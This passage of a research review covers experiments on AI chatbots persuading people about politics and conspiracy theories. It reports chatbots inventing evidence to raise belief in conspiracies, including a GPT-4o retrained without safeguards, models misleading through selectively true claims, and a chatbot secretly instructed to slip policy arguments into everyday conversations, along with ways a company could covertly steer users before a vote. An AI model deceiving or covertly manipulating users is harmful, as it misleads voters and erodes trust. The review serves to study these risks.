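Even if claims are the cause, they could work in several ways. Each claim might add a little. A long list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data cannot separate these explanations. The difference matters a great deal to voters, because a voter persuaded in the first way is learning something, provided the claims are true,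 while a voter persuaded in the last way has only noticed that the chatbot made a lot of arguments.

The experiments did show that people are bad at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to how much people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned something just as often from false claims as from true ones. Some of the chatbots were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, but people could not tell which kind they were talking to.

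### Newer models and campaign adverts

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that telling a chatbot to use information does not always make it more persuasive. They ran two experiments with 19,145 participants on two American issues, a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. For the first experiment, they copied the information prompt word for word from the *Science* study. For the second, in November 2025, they used Grok 4 again but newer models from the other companies, and each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of people who adopted the chatbot's position.

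| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use information | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

Claude was the most persuasive model overall and Grok the least. In the first experiment, an earlier version of Claude also ranked first, and Grok 4 ranked at or near the bottom. But the ranking depends heavily on the instructions. GPT-5 was the most persuasive model when it wasn't told how to persuade and the least persuasive when told to use information. GPT-4.1 also did relatively worse with that instruction in the first experiment. Most of the other gaps in the table are small compared with their uncertainty.

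Chen and colleagues then had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten styles of persuasion. The use of named sources and numbers was unrelated to how far people's opinions moved. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to ring a state representative, had the strongest link. The claim-density account could still be right, because the ratings measured how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims the chatbot made. The calls to action may also be a result of persuasion, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who already agrees with it. Still, an instruction that roughly halves GPT-5's effect cannot be a general way to make chatbots more persuasive.

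Their first experiment also compared chatbots with real campaign adverts. On college tuition, a video advert of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised support by 13.6 points. A technical fault had replaced the advert with a blank page, so the researchers estimated its effect using an adjusted figure from an earlier study, 5.9 points. The chatbots had the larger effect on both issues, but people also spent far more time with them than with the adverts.

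An ordinary advert scored 13.5 points in these surveys. By comparison, campaign contact over ballot measures typically moves people about 3 points, and adverts for presidential candidates less than 1. The gap suggests that the survey conditions, where paid participants watch to the end and answer straight away, inflate all the effects. The ratio of the chatbot's effect to the advert's is more informative than either number, and on these two issues it was about 1.5 and 2.3.

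### Why an earlier review found a draw

In December 2025, the same month as the *Science* study, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reached a much less dramatic conclusion. It combined 12 estimates from seven studies comparing language models with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 SD in the models' favour, which is indistinguishable from zero.

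The contest with experts doesn't contradict this, because the two cover different models and formats. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching in May 2025, so the newest model they included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and five of their 12 estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven of the 12 compared single written messages. A model writing one message of fixed length can't use its speed, which mattered in the experiment with slowed chatbots.

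The 12 estimates behind the average also vary a lot, mostly because of real differences between the studies. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed several factors together, the models did better in conversations than in single messages. That fits the British results, but with so few estimates the findings could easily change. The same analysis also suggests that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

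Almost half of the participants in the review came from a single paper, which found chatbots and human campaign messages about equally persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le, who were among its authors, later found that newer models were more persuasive than adverts. The earlier finding was probably accurate for the models of 2024, but it no longer holds for conversations with the models of 2026.

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate from two survey experiments that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Traditional methods were still easier to scale up, so a chatbot that is more persuasive per conversation is not necessarily the better choice for a campaign. A television advert reaches people who never asked for it, whereas a chatbot needs someone willing to talk, and experiments with paid participants reveal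 little about how often that happens in daily life.

### What remains after months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone from the contest again. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the three experiments on opinions answered the same questions again.

| | Straight after | 5 to 10 months later | 95% interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
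| Chatbots | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About 15 per cent of the chatbots' effect remained. In the *Science* study, about 40 per cent remained after a month. Together, these results suggest that the effect fades quickly in the first weeks and more slowly afterwards, though the two studies used different models and questions.

A lasting shift of 1.9 points is small, but it came from a single conversation with a median length of 14 minutes. If the standard deviation of the answers is around 25 points, the shift is about 0.08 standard deviations. That is roughly the effect of campaign contact on ballot measures, and most of those campaign effects were measured much sooner after the contact. The shift's persistence also makes it less likely that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since people have little reason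 to keep that up for most of a year.

The researchers had not planned the follow-up in advance, and it cannot show what repeated conversations would do. A chatbot that someone uses every day could have a much larger effect than any measured in these experiments if each conversation adds to the last, but further conversations might add nothing if people mostly hear the same claims again.

### Petitions and donations

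An opinion recorded on a 0–100 scale affects a government only if someone acts on it, so in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions. Two experiments with 14,779 British adults covered ten causes, including nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the welfare of mother pigs. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate page and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

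In the first experiment, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had talked to a chatbot about a neutral subject such as recycling. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely. They also gave slightly more of their study bonus to the organisation. Signing takes a minute and costs nothing, so we can infer little from these figures about whether a chatbot could get someone to attend a protest or vote.

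Surprisingly, the chatbots that shifted opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures, so changing minds and prompting action seemed to be separate skills. In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies, including appeals to emotion, step-by-step plans for acting, and facts about the issue. Facts were among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. A chatbot free to mix all the strategies collected the most signatures, with a gain of 23.7 points.

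Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that studies of opinion may be a poor guide to behaviour. That is a reasonable warning, but the evidence that the two are completely unrelated is thin. They compared only 15 versions of the chatbot in one experiment and eight in the other, where all eight strategies produced fairly similar numbers of signatures. They could therefore have missed a moderate link between opinion and action.

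In the last part of the contest with humans, Hackenburg and colleagues applied what they had learned. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what a donation achieves. Others chatted with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the chatbot by about 21p. When participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

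In the petition experiments, the chatbots mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A lobby could therefore look popular without changing anyone's mind. If its chatbot asked people who already dislike the tax on second homes to sign a petition, the finance ministry would receive thousands of genuine signatures.

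## Arguing for candidates and for conspiracy theories

The UK experiments suggested that false claims do not make a chatbot more persuasive, but also that people rarely notice them. This leaves unclear whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it argues for the side that is right. We might expect so, because that side should have more and better evidence. Researchers have looked for this advantage in election campaigns, where both sides have true things to say, and with conspiracy theories, where one side is usually wrong.

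### Chatbots for opposing candidates

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned voters to chatbots that argued for opposing candidates. In the United States, 2,306 people took part about two months before the 2024 presidential election. Each person picked the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them, explained why, and exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot was given the person's candidate preference, and its system prompt included instructions to be respectful and use facts. Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, but the instructions given to American participants described it as neutral.

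Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments in Canada in the week before the April 2025 federal election and in Poland in the two weeks before the May 2025 presidential election. They also tested chatbots on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The table shows the gap, on a 0–100 scale, between people who had talked to chatbots arguing for opposite sides.

| Vote | People in the experiment | Gap with normal instructions | Gap when told to avoid facts |
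|---|---|---|---|
| US president | 2,306 | 2.9 | Not tested |
| Canadian federal election | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Polish president | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| Massachusetts, people without a strong view | 193 | 22.7 | Not tested |

Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots that moved people in opposite directions. In Canada and Poland, each chatbot moved people about 5 points from where they had started. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) gives a figure of about 10 points for opposition voters, which matches the gap rather than the average effect of one chatbot.

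Waldron also reports that the American effect was about four times that of traditional adverts. This figure is based on the largest result, a shift of 3.9 points among likely Trump voters who discussed policy with the pro-Harris chatbot. Likely Harris voters moved only 1.5 points towards Trump. Voting intentions may be a fairer basis for comparison. After the conversations, the share intending to vote for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2.1 percentage points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump, compared with 0.7 for the television adverts that Coppock and colleagues tested in 2016.

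The Canadian and Polish results are more surprising, because campaign contact usually has almost no effect so close to a general election. Voters may have had more to learn about those candidates. Mark Carney had led Canada's Liberal Party for less than two months, whereas nearly every American already had a view of Trump. Rand, a senior author of the study, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade. Survey conditions probably also inflated the effects, as in other chatbot experiments.

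The American chatbots also tried to influence turnout by urging their candidate's supporters to vote and giving opponents reasons to stay home. Supporters rated themselves about 2.5 points more likely to vote on a 0–100 scale, but opponents' intentions did not detectably change.

In Massachusetts, strong opponents of legalisation who talked to a "vote yes" chatbot ended up 14.8 points more supportive than opponents whose chatbot argued that cats are better than dogs. Strong supporters who talked to a "vote no" chatbot ended up 5.6 points less supportive than supporters in the comparison group. Only about 500 people took part, and the first effect could be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. Still, earlier campaign research would predict larger effects on a ballot measure than on a presidential race.

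More than a month later, Lin and colleagues surveyed the American participants again and estimated that about a third of the initial change remained. They based this on whether the people who had moved furthest straight after the conversation were still furthest from their original view. A direct comparison of the groups that had talked to each chatbot gave an effect about a quarter of the original size and not statistically distinguishable from zero, though they note that this comparison can easily miss a small effect. The evidence that the shift in candidate preference lasted is therefore weaker than the figure of a third suggests.

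### Facts and accuracy in the election experiments

Telling the chatbots to avoid facts cut their effect by more than half in Canada and by more than three quarters in Poland. Lin and colleagues assigned this instruction at random, but chatbots that followed it also asked fewer thought-provoking questions and did less to answer objections in advance. The test shows only that chatbots persuade better when they cite evidence, whether or not the evidence is true.

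Lin and colleagues used an AI model with web search to rate the accuracy of the chatbots' statements from 0 to 100. In the United States, the pro-Trump chatbot's average was 22.5 points below the pro-Harris chatbot's. The chatbots supporting the right-leaning candidate were also about 3 points less accurate in Canada and about 6 points less accurate in Poland. In Massachusetts, the two sides' accuracy did not differ significantly. When the researchers gave the American participants' opening messages to 12 other models, the replies supporting Trump were again less accurate.

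A biased fact-checker could produce the same pattern, so Lin and colleagues showed 80 of its verdicts to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. On average, the group agreed with every verdict. The exact scores are less reliable because the fact-checker also graded opinions. It gave 0 out of 100 to both a passage praising Trump's integrity and one praising Harris's openness.

The reason for the difference is unclear. Waldron reports that Gordon Pennycook, another senior author, compared it with the repeated finding that right-wing social media users share more inaccurate information than left-wing users. Vargiu and Nai (2025) suggest in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what the models "know". They also note that the chatbots made false claims despite instructions to be factual.

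The more accurate chatbot was not always more persuasive. The pro-Harris chatbot was both more accurate and more persuasive, which fits the idea that truth has an advantage. But in Poland both chatbots moved people 5.2 points, although one was more accurate, and in Canada the less accurate one had a slightly larger effect. Elections are also a poor test of this idea, because candidates differ in many ways besides how much a chatbot can truthfully say for them.

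### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

A conspiracy theory attributes an event to a secret plot by powerful people. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), believers described a theory in their own words, and a chatbot answered with evidence against that version. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still present two months later. The result contradicts the view, held by many psychologists, that facts could do little against such theories because believers at some level want them to be true.

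Later experiments suggest that the method worked because of the evidence in the replies. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published a study of antisemitic conspiracy theories that summarises research showing that the effect came mainly from the replies' factual content. According to Waldron, the method also worked when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so it did not depend on special faith in AI. Pennycook concluded that "evidence matters much more than we thought it did", MIT Sloan reported. The technology could also be used to convince people of conspiracy theories, according to the same article.

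### Talking people into them

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. They then talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the chatbot was allowed to invent evidence.

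The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that researchers had retrained to remove nearly all its safeguards. The chatbot raised participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.7 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects was small enough to be due to chance. One participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and their belief rose from 49 to 99 after the chatbot cited supposed classified documents and laboratory tests.

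The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place. It argued for the theories just as readily and was almost as effective, raising belief by 11.9 points when arguing for them and lowering it by 12.9 when arguing against them.

We should be careful about concluding that chatbots promote and debunk theories equally well, because none of the experiments had a control group whose chatbot argued neither for nor against the theory. If thinking about a theory for several minutes makes people slightly more sceptical, the chatbot's true effect is larger when it promotes a theory and smaller when it debunks one. Such a shift would not change the gap of about 25 points between the two groups, so the gap is the more reliable result.

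The averages also obscure the fact that large shifts in belief were more common with debunking. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people in the debunking group moved at least 40 points in the chatbot's direction, compared with 8 per cent of those whose chatbot promoted the theory. Promotion more often produced small changes, which left people thinking the theory might have some truth to it.

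In the first experiment, people's trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after the misleading chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 after the debunking chatbot argued against one. People also rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger, said it had told them more that was new to them, and found it more collaborative. The second experiment gave similar results. Costello and colleagues suggest that people had chosen theories they found partly believable, so the debunking chatbot had to challenge their judgement while the misleading one confirmed it. Sycophantic chatbots have a similar appeal. But in a combined analysis of all four experiments, people rated the debunking chatbots slightly higher. The paper does not explain the contradiction, so the advantage in trust may not extend beyond GPT-4o.

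### Correcting the false beliefs

For ethical reasons, everyone who had talked to a misleading chatbot then learned that it had probably used false information. A new chatbot that could see the whole conversation went through the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In the second, it ended up about 3 points below where it had started.

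It is encouraging that people did not cling to what they had just come to believe. But the correction came within minutes, began with an admission of deception, and covered exactly what the person had heard. A voter misled by a chatbot at home is unlikely to get such a correction. Because the researchers corrected everyone, the experiments also cannot show how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

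### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues added an instruction for the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It remained as effective at debunking conspiracy theories as before, but became much less effective at promoting them.

Belief rose less in the third experiment than in the second for two reasons. In about 15 per cent of conversations, GPT-4o did not promote the theory it was supposed to promote. Often it started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, it argued for the theory, but with only 64 per cent of the effect it had in the second experiment. Together, these figures imply an average rise of roughly 4 points, instead of 12. The comparison is between separate experiments with different participants, whose average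 age was 59 in the second and 48 in the third, though age did not reliably predict how much people's beliefs changed.

As the remaining effect shows, the remedy is limited because a chatbot can mislead people with true statements. For example, NASA probably erased its original recordings of the first moon landing. A chatbot that mentions this but omits the surviving copies of the broadcast makes a hoax sound more likely without saying anything false. Even without the rule, most of what GPT-4o said in favour of conspiracy theories was accurate. In the quarter of those conversations with the highest accuracy scores, belief still rose by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and by 5 in the third. Checking each claim separately would miss this kind of deception.

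The fourth experiment used four leading models of the time with their usual safeguards. Three of them mostly did as they were told:

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |

Claude raised belief the most while making the smallest share of false claims. Three models are too few to show a pattern, but the result fits the UK findings.

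When told to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 instead argued against it in 62.5 per cent of conversations and refused outright in about 16 per cent. Fewer than 4 per cent of its claims were false, and the people it was told to persuade became 14 points more sceptical of the theory. OpenAI had therefore released a capable model that mostly did not comply, while the other three companies' models complied in 88 to 97 per cent of conversations.

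An accuracy instruction in the system prompt helps honest operators avoid misleading people by accident, but a dishonest operator can simply leave it out. GPT-5.2 resisted a prompt that explicitly allowed it to invent evidence, which gives some protection against dishonest operators too. Neither would stop someone from running an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

### What people would post

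People in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it, but they did not publish anything. Debunking changed their answers much more than promotion did. After a debunking conversation, the proportion of people who would probably share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22 points. When the chatbots promoted the theory, Claude and Grok each raised the proportion who would post in support by about 9 points, and Gemini by 4, but these increases could all be due to chance.

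Costello and colleagues think people are more careful about what they say in public, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, a chatbot that spreads a conspiracy theory may convince many people but get few of them to pass it on. The result has a weakness, though, because posting against a conspiracy theory is the respectable answer to give a researcher. People may be less cautious on an anonymous account or among friends who already believe. Private belief also matters on its own, since people vote in secret.

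### The case for optimism

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford (2025) draws a hopeful conclusion from the studies by Lin and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues. He argues that chatbots persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and have no secret psychological technique. He points out that books can also be full of lies, and that societies have lived with books for centuries. He expects persuasion that goes against the facts to be temporary, because voters hear from other sources and will stop trusting models that lie to them.

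Ethan Porter, a researcher at George Washington University, told Scientific American that facts "can form the bedrock of successful persuasion" even when they conflict with what people already believe. Vargiu and Nai take some hope from the finding that people responded to civility and facts. The philosopher Adina Roskies also found the results encouraging, but warned in the same Scientific American article that "people are swayed by apparent facts, regardless of their accuracy".

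The conspiracy experiments, which came out after Stafford wrote, support Roskies's warning. Debunking works because people respond to evidence, but someone in the middle of a conversation usually can't check what the chatbot says, so invented evidence can work in the same way. Rand told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that lies are not more compelling than the truth. The evidence so far supports this, but Stafford's argument requires lies to be less compelling than the truth, and the experiments did not find that on average.

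The evidence gives more support to his point about competing sources. The corrections worked, and debunking had the larger effect on what people said they would post. If chatbots on both sides reached the same people, the accurate side might well persuade more of them. But a campaign to mislead the public would target people who hear only its side.

Stafford's prediction about trust remains untested. People trusted AI more after the misleading conversations, but Costello and colleagues measured this before telling them about the deception. To find out whether a chatbot loses influence once people learn it has lied, researchers would need to measure trust again after telling them, and then test whether the same people still believed the next thing a chatbot told them.

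## Eight weeks of hidden persuasion in ordinary use

In nearly all persuasion experiments so far, researchers paid people to discuss a political subject with a chatbot. In everyday use, people mostly ask chatbots about other things, so a company that wanted to sway its users would have to wait for the subject to come up or raise it itself. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well that works. They built their own chatbot, let voters get used to it for four weeks, and then secretly instructed it to argue against some of its users' views for eight more weeks.

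### The experiment

The study compared overt persuasion, in which the chatbot openly argues a point for the whole conversation, with stealth persuasion, in which it slips its arguments into conversations about other things.

The subject was universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose it to give the chatbot a good chance of persuading people. Politicians seldom discuss UBI, so few Americans have firm views on it, and it can come up naturally in a conversation about jobs or money. It is also a policy that AI companies might want to promote, as an answer to unemployment caused by AI.

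In the summer of 2026 the researchers emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The chatbot could search the web, speak and remember preferences that people imported from the chatbot they already used. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, or on Claude Sonnet 5 if the user preferred. During the first four weeks, people earned money for tasks such as planning a trip, and their average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

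The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The control group of 1,106 kept the ordinary chatbot. Another 632 kept it too, but had one overt conversation about UBI with a separate chatbot in the final survey. The remaining 1,422 got the stealth version, which argued for UBI with people who opposed it and against UBI with people who supported it. Everyone earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

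The hidden instruction told the model to add one or two sentences about UBI, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty. Someone who asked how to budget after losing a job might get the advice plus a remark that a basic income would help in such cases. A second model checked these remarks, and the software deleted closing paragraphs in which they seemed forced.

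| | Stealth, eight weeks | Overt, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude to UBI (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero on the attitude scale, and only because Velez and colleagues had decided in advance to test for movement in one direction. It is not distinguishable from zero on the yes-or-no question. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment also found no effect and no sign of one building up. Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved people 0.05 points on a five-point scale, about as much as one television advert moved ratings of presidential candidates in 2016.

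The tenfold gap between the two methods is partly due to timing. People answered the questions minutes after the overt conversation, whereas someone in the stealth group might have last read an argument about UBI weeks earlier. In the UK experiments, about 40 per cent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the overt effect here faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.14 SD after a month, four times the stealth effect instead of ten. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later that would have measured this, but cancelled it because the first stealth result was so small.

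### Receiving the argument and accepting it

A hidden argument can fail because the user never sees it, or because she sees it and isn't convinced. Both happened here.

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across UBI, but the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of the group had not seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and put suggested questions about money on the home screen. By the end, 60 per cent of the group had seen a mention, but some mentions were too even-handed to count as persuasion. Only 44 per cent had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued for its assigned side.

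The chatbot would have had fewer chances to persuade users on most other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8 per cent of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for immigration and 0.04 per cent for abortion.

Missed exposure roughly halved the effect in the stealth group, and even among people who met the intended argument, the effect was about five times smaller than in the overt conversation. Among people who took the final survey, being in the stealth group raised the chance of meeting the argument by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had moved as far as people did in the overt conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD. The actual effect was 0.034 SD. Dividing it by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on the people who met the argument, compared with 0.36 SD in the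 overt conversation.

The models could persuade people when they argued openly. In a separate test before launch, a single overt conversation about UBI moved paid participants 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. A passing remark is a much weaker form of persuasion. The sentences naming UBI totaled 54 words in a typical stealth conversation and 212 in a typical overt one, where users could also object and get an answer. People who encountered the stealth argument at all did so fewer than three times on average in eight weeks.

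The effect also seems to fade fast. The stealth group had moved 0.099 SD among people who had a conversation suited to UBI within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had one in the previous week. Velez and colleagues ran this comparison after seeing the data, and the people in it may differ from the rest in other ways, so it is only suggestive.

People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for UBI received more than twice as many persuasive remarks, but were no more persuaded. This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't work, because the group with the most openings averaged only 1.9 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.8 for the group with the fewest. One extra remark would probably have so little effect that the study could easily have missed it.

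### What users noticed

At the end, people in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot felt biased and that it was trying to persuade them. Both differences were about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. Ratings for the overt chatbot were more than a standard deviation higher on both questions.

The stealth group was also a little less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company using hidden persuasion could drive customers away, but the evidence for this is thin. The differences only just reached statistical significance, trust in the chatbot did not fall, and the stealth group sent about as many messages as the others. But the researchers were paying people to keep chatting, so the message counts could not have shown much of a drop. All participants had also agreed at the start that they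 might encounter persuasive material, which may have made them more watchful than ordinary customers.

### What a more forceful company could do

The study tests one method, a subtle change to the system prompt. A company could make its chatbot push a view more forcefully, but that would be easier to detect. Grok attracted immediate attention in May 2025 when it brought up South African politics in conversations about baseball. Velez and colleagues also checked how users might react to a more insistent chatbot. They took 437 messages to which the stealth chatbot had replied with a remark about UBI, had a model write new replies under the overt instruction, and scored both sets of replies with a reward model trained on people's preferences. The stealth replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher.

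The experiment also hints at several subtler options. In three weeks, the news story and suggested questions nearly doubled the share of people who had seen UBI mentioned. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken 11 weeks longer. Every group got these features, so they did not look like persuasion. A company that controls the home screen can therefore create its own opportunities for persuasion without changing any of the chatbot's answers.

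A company could also wait for users to raise the subject. In July, before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. A random half got a version with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the other half got a balanced one. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 SD, five times the later stealth effect. Three weeks later 0.10 SD remained, and after nine weeks the effect was no longer detectable. The researchers had not registered this side test in advance, but it suggests that a hidden slant works reasonably well on people already talking about the subject.

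If the effect of a remark fades within days, a company would also do better to concentrate its hints in the last days before a vote than to spread them over eight weeks.

Velez and colleagues note that a company could also train the model to be persuasive, as the UK researchers did, or have it draw on slanted sources, but they tested neither. They also point out that many features of the study made persuasion easier than usual. Participants were paid to talk to the chatbot at least ten times a week, and views on the subject should be easy to change. They would expect even less persuasion on abortion or a presidential race. The participants were not typical voters either, since 52 per cent were Democrats and 16 per cent Republicans.

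The effect of trust is harder to judge. People who trusted the chatbot before the experiment moved 0.060 SD and those who didn't moved 0.021 SD, but the difference could be due to chance. Four weeks may also be too short to build the trust that some people have in a chatbot they have used for years.

### How often people ask chatbots about politics

Because of the social media test, it matters how many voters bring up politics themselves. Few did before the midterm elections of November 2026. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined, and 0.51 per cent were about elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in only 0.01 per cent. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, 0.7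 per cent of conversations concerned the midterms.

These percentages are shares of conversations. The share of people who have at least one conversation about the election is larger. Someone who talks to a chatbot ten times a week has 80 conversations in eight weeks. If each had a 0.51 per cent chance of being about the election, the chance of having at least one such conversation would be about a third. The true share of people is probably lower, because those who follow politics will have many such conversations and others will have none.

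Surveys give a lower figure. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8 per cent of American adults said in mid-October that they were using chatbots for election information, although about half use chatbots for something. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 21 per cent had used AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, or planned to, in a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre NORC. Counting people who only planned to use AI probably explains much of the gap between the two surveys.

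Political use of Claude rose steeply as the vote approached. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5 per cent were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, a separate analysis of Anthropic's data, also found that people sought more political information near elections and wanted facts more than recommendations.

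Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in low-profile contests, such as elections for judges and ballot measures. Voters know little about these contests and have no strong loyalties in them, and campaign contact has worked best on ballot measures. The few voters who let a chatbot help them choose therefore tend to do so in the contests where their votes are easiest to change.

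### Multiplying reach by effect

Suppose a state with a million voters holds a referendum on the tax on second homes. A lobby can try to reach voters with its own chatbot, or a chatbot company can make its existing product favor one side. The table combines the measured effects with rough estimates of how many voters each chatbot would reach, assuming that half of all voters use chatbots and half of those use this company's.

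| Method | Voters reached | Assumed effect (points) | Votes gained | Share of all voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby texts everyone, and 1.7% reply to its chatbot | 17,000 | 21 | 3,570 | 0.36% |
| Company slips arguments into ordinary conversations | 250,000 | 1 | 2,500 | 0.25% |
| Company slants its answers to the 8% who ask about the election | 40,000 | 8 | 3,200 | 0.32% |

The 1.7 per cent is the response rate one campaign reported for its chatbot in 2026 (Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). The 8 points in the last row are the 0.17 SD from the social media test, converted into votes.

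All three methods shift the electorate by about a third of a percentage point. A method that is 21 times as persuasive as another can have about the same total effect if it reaches only one voter in 60 while the weaker one reaches a quarter of the electorate. The Velez experiment is reassuring about the effect on each chatbot user, but a company with millions of users reaches far more people than a research team does.

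The figures are closer to an upper estimate than to a forecast. In the campaign that reported the 1.7 per cent, only 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. If only those people had a real conversation, the lobby gains between about 360 and 710 votes. Participants in the experiment also heard arguments against their existing views, so everyone could shift towards the argument, whereas a lobby pushing one way can gain nothing from voters who already agree. Most of the effect would fade unless the conversation took place shortly before the vote. The middle row is based on an estimated effect that may be zero. Across that estimate's interval, the outcome ranges from 4,000 votes lost to more than 9,000 gained.

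Cost is less of an obstacle than reach. Zhongren Chen and colleagues at Yale estimate that chatbots can persuade voters for $48 to $75 each, less than traditional methods cost. Simon (2026) notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that this estimate already includes the price of getting people's attention. The first experiment behind it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model than today's. Hedrih reports that the costs come from simulations, so they depend on assumptions about how many people respond.

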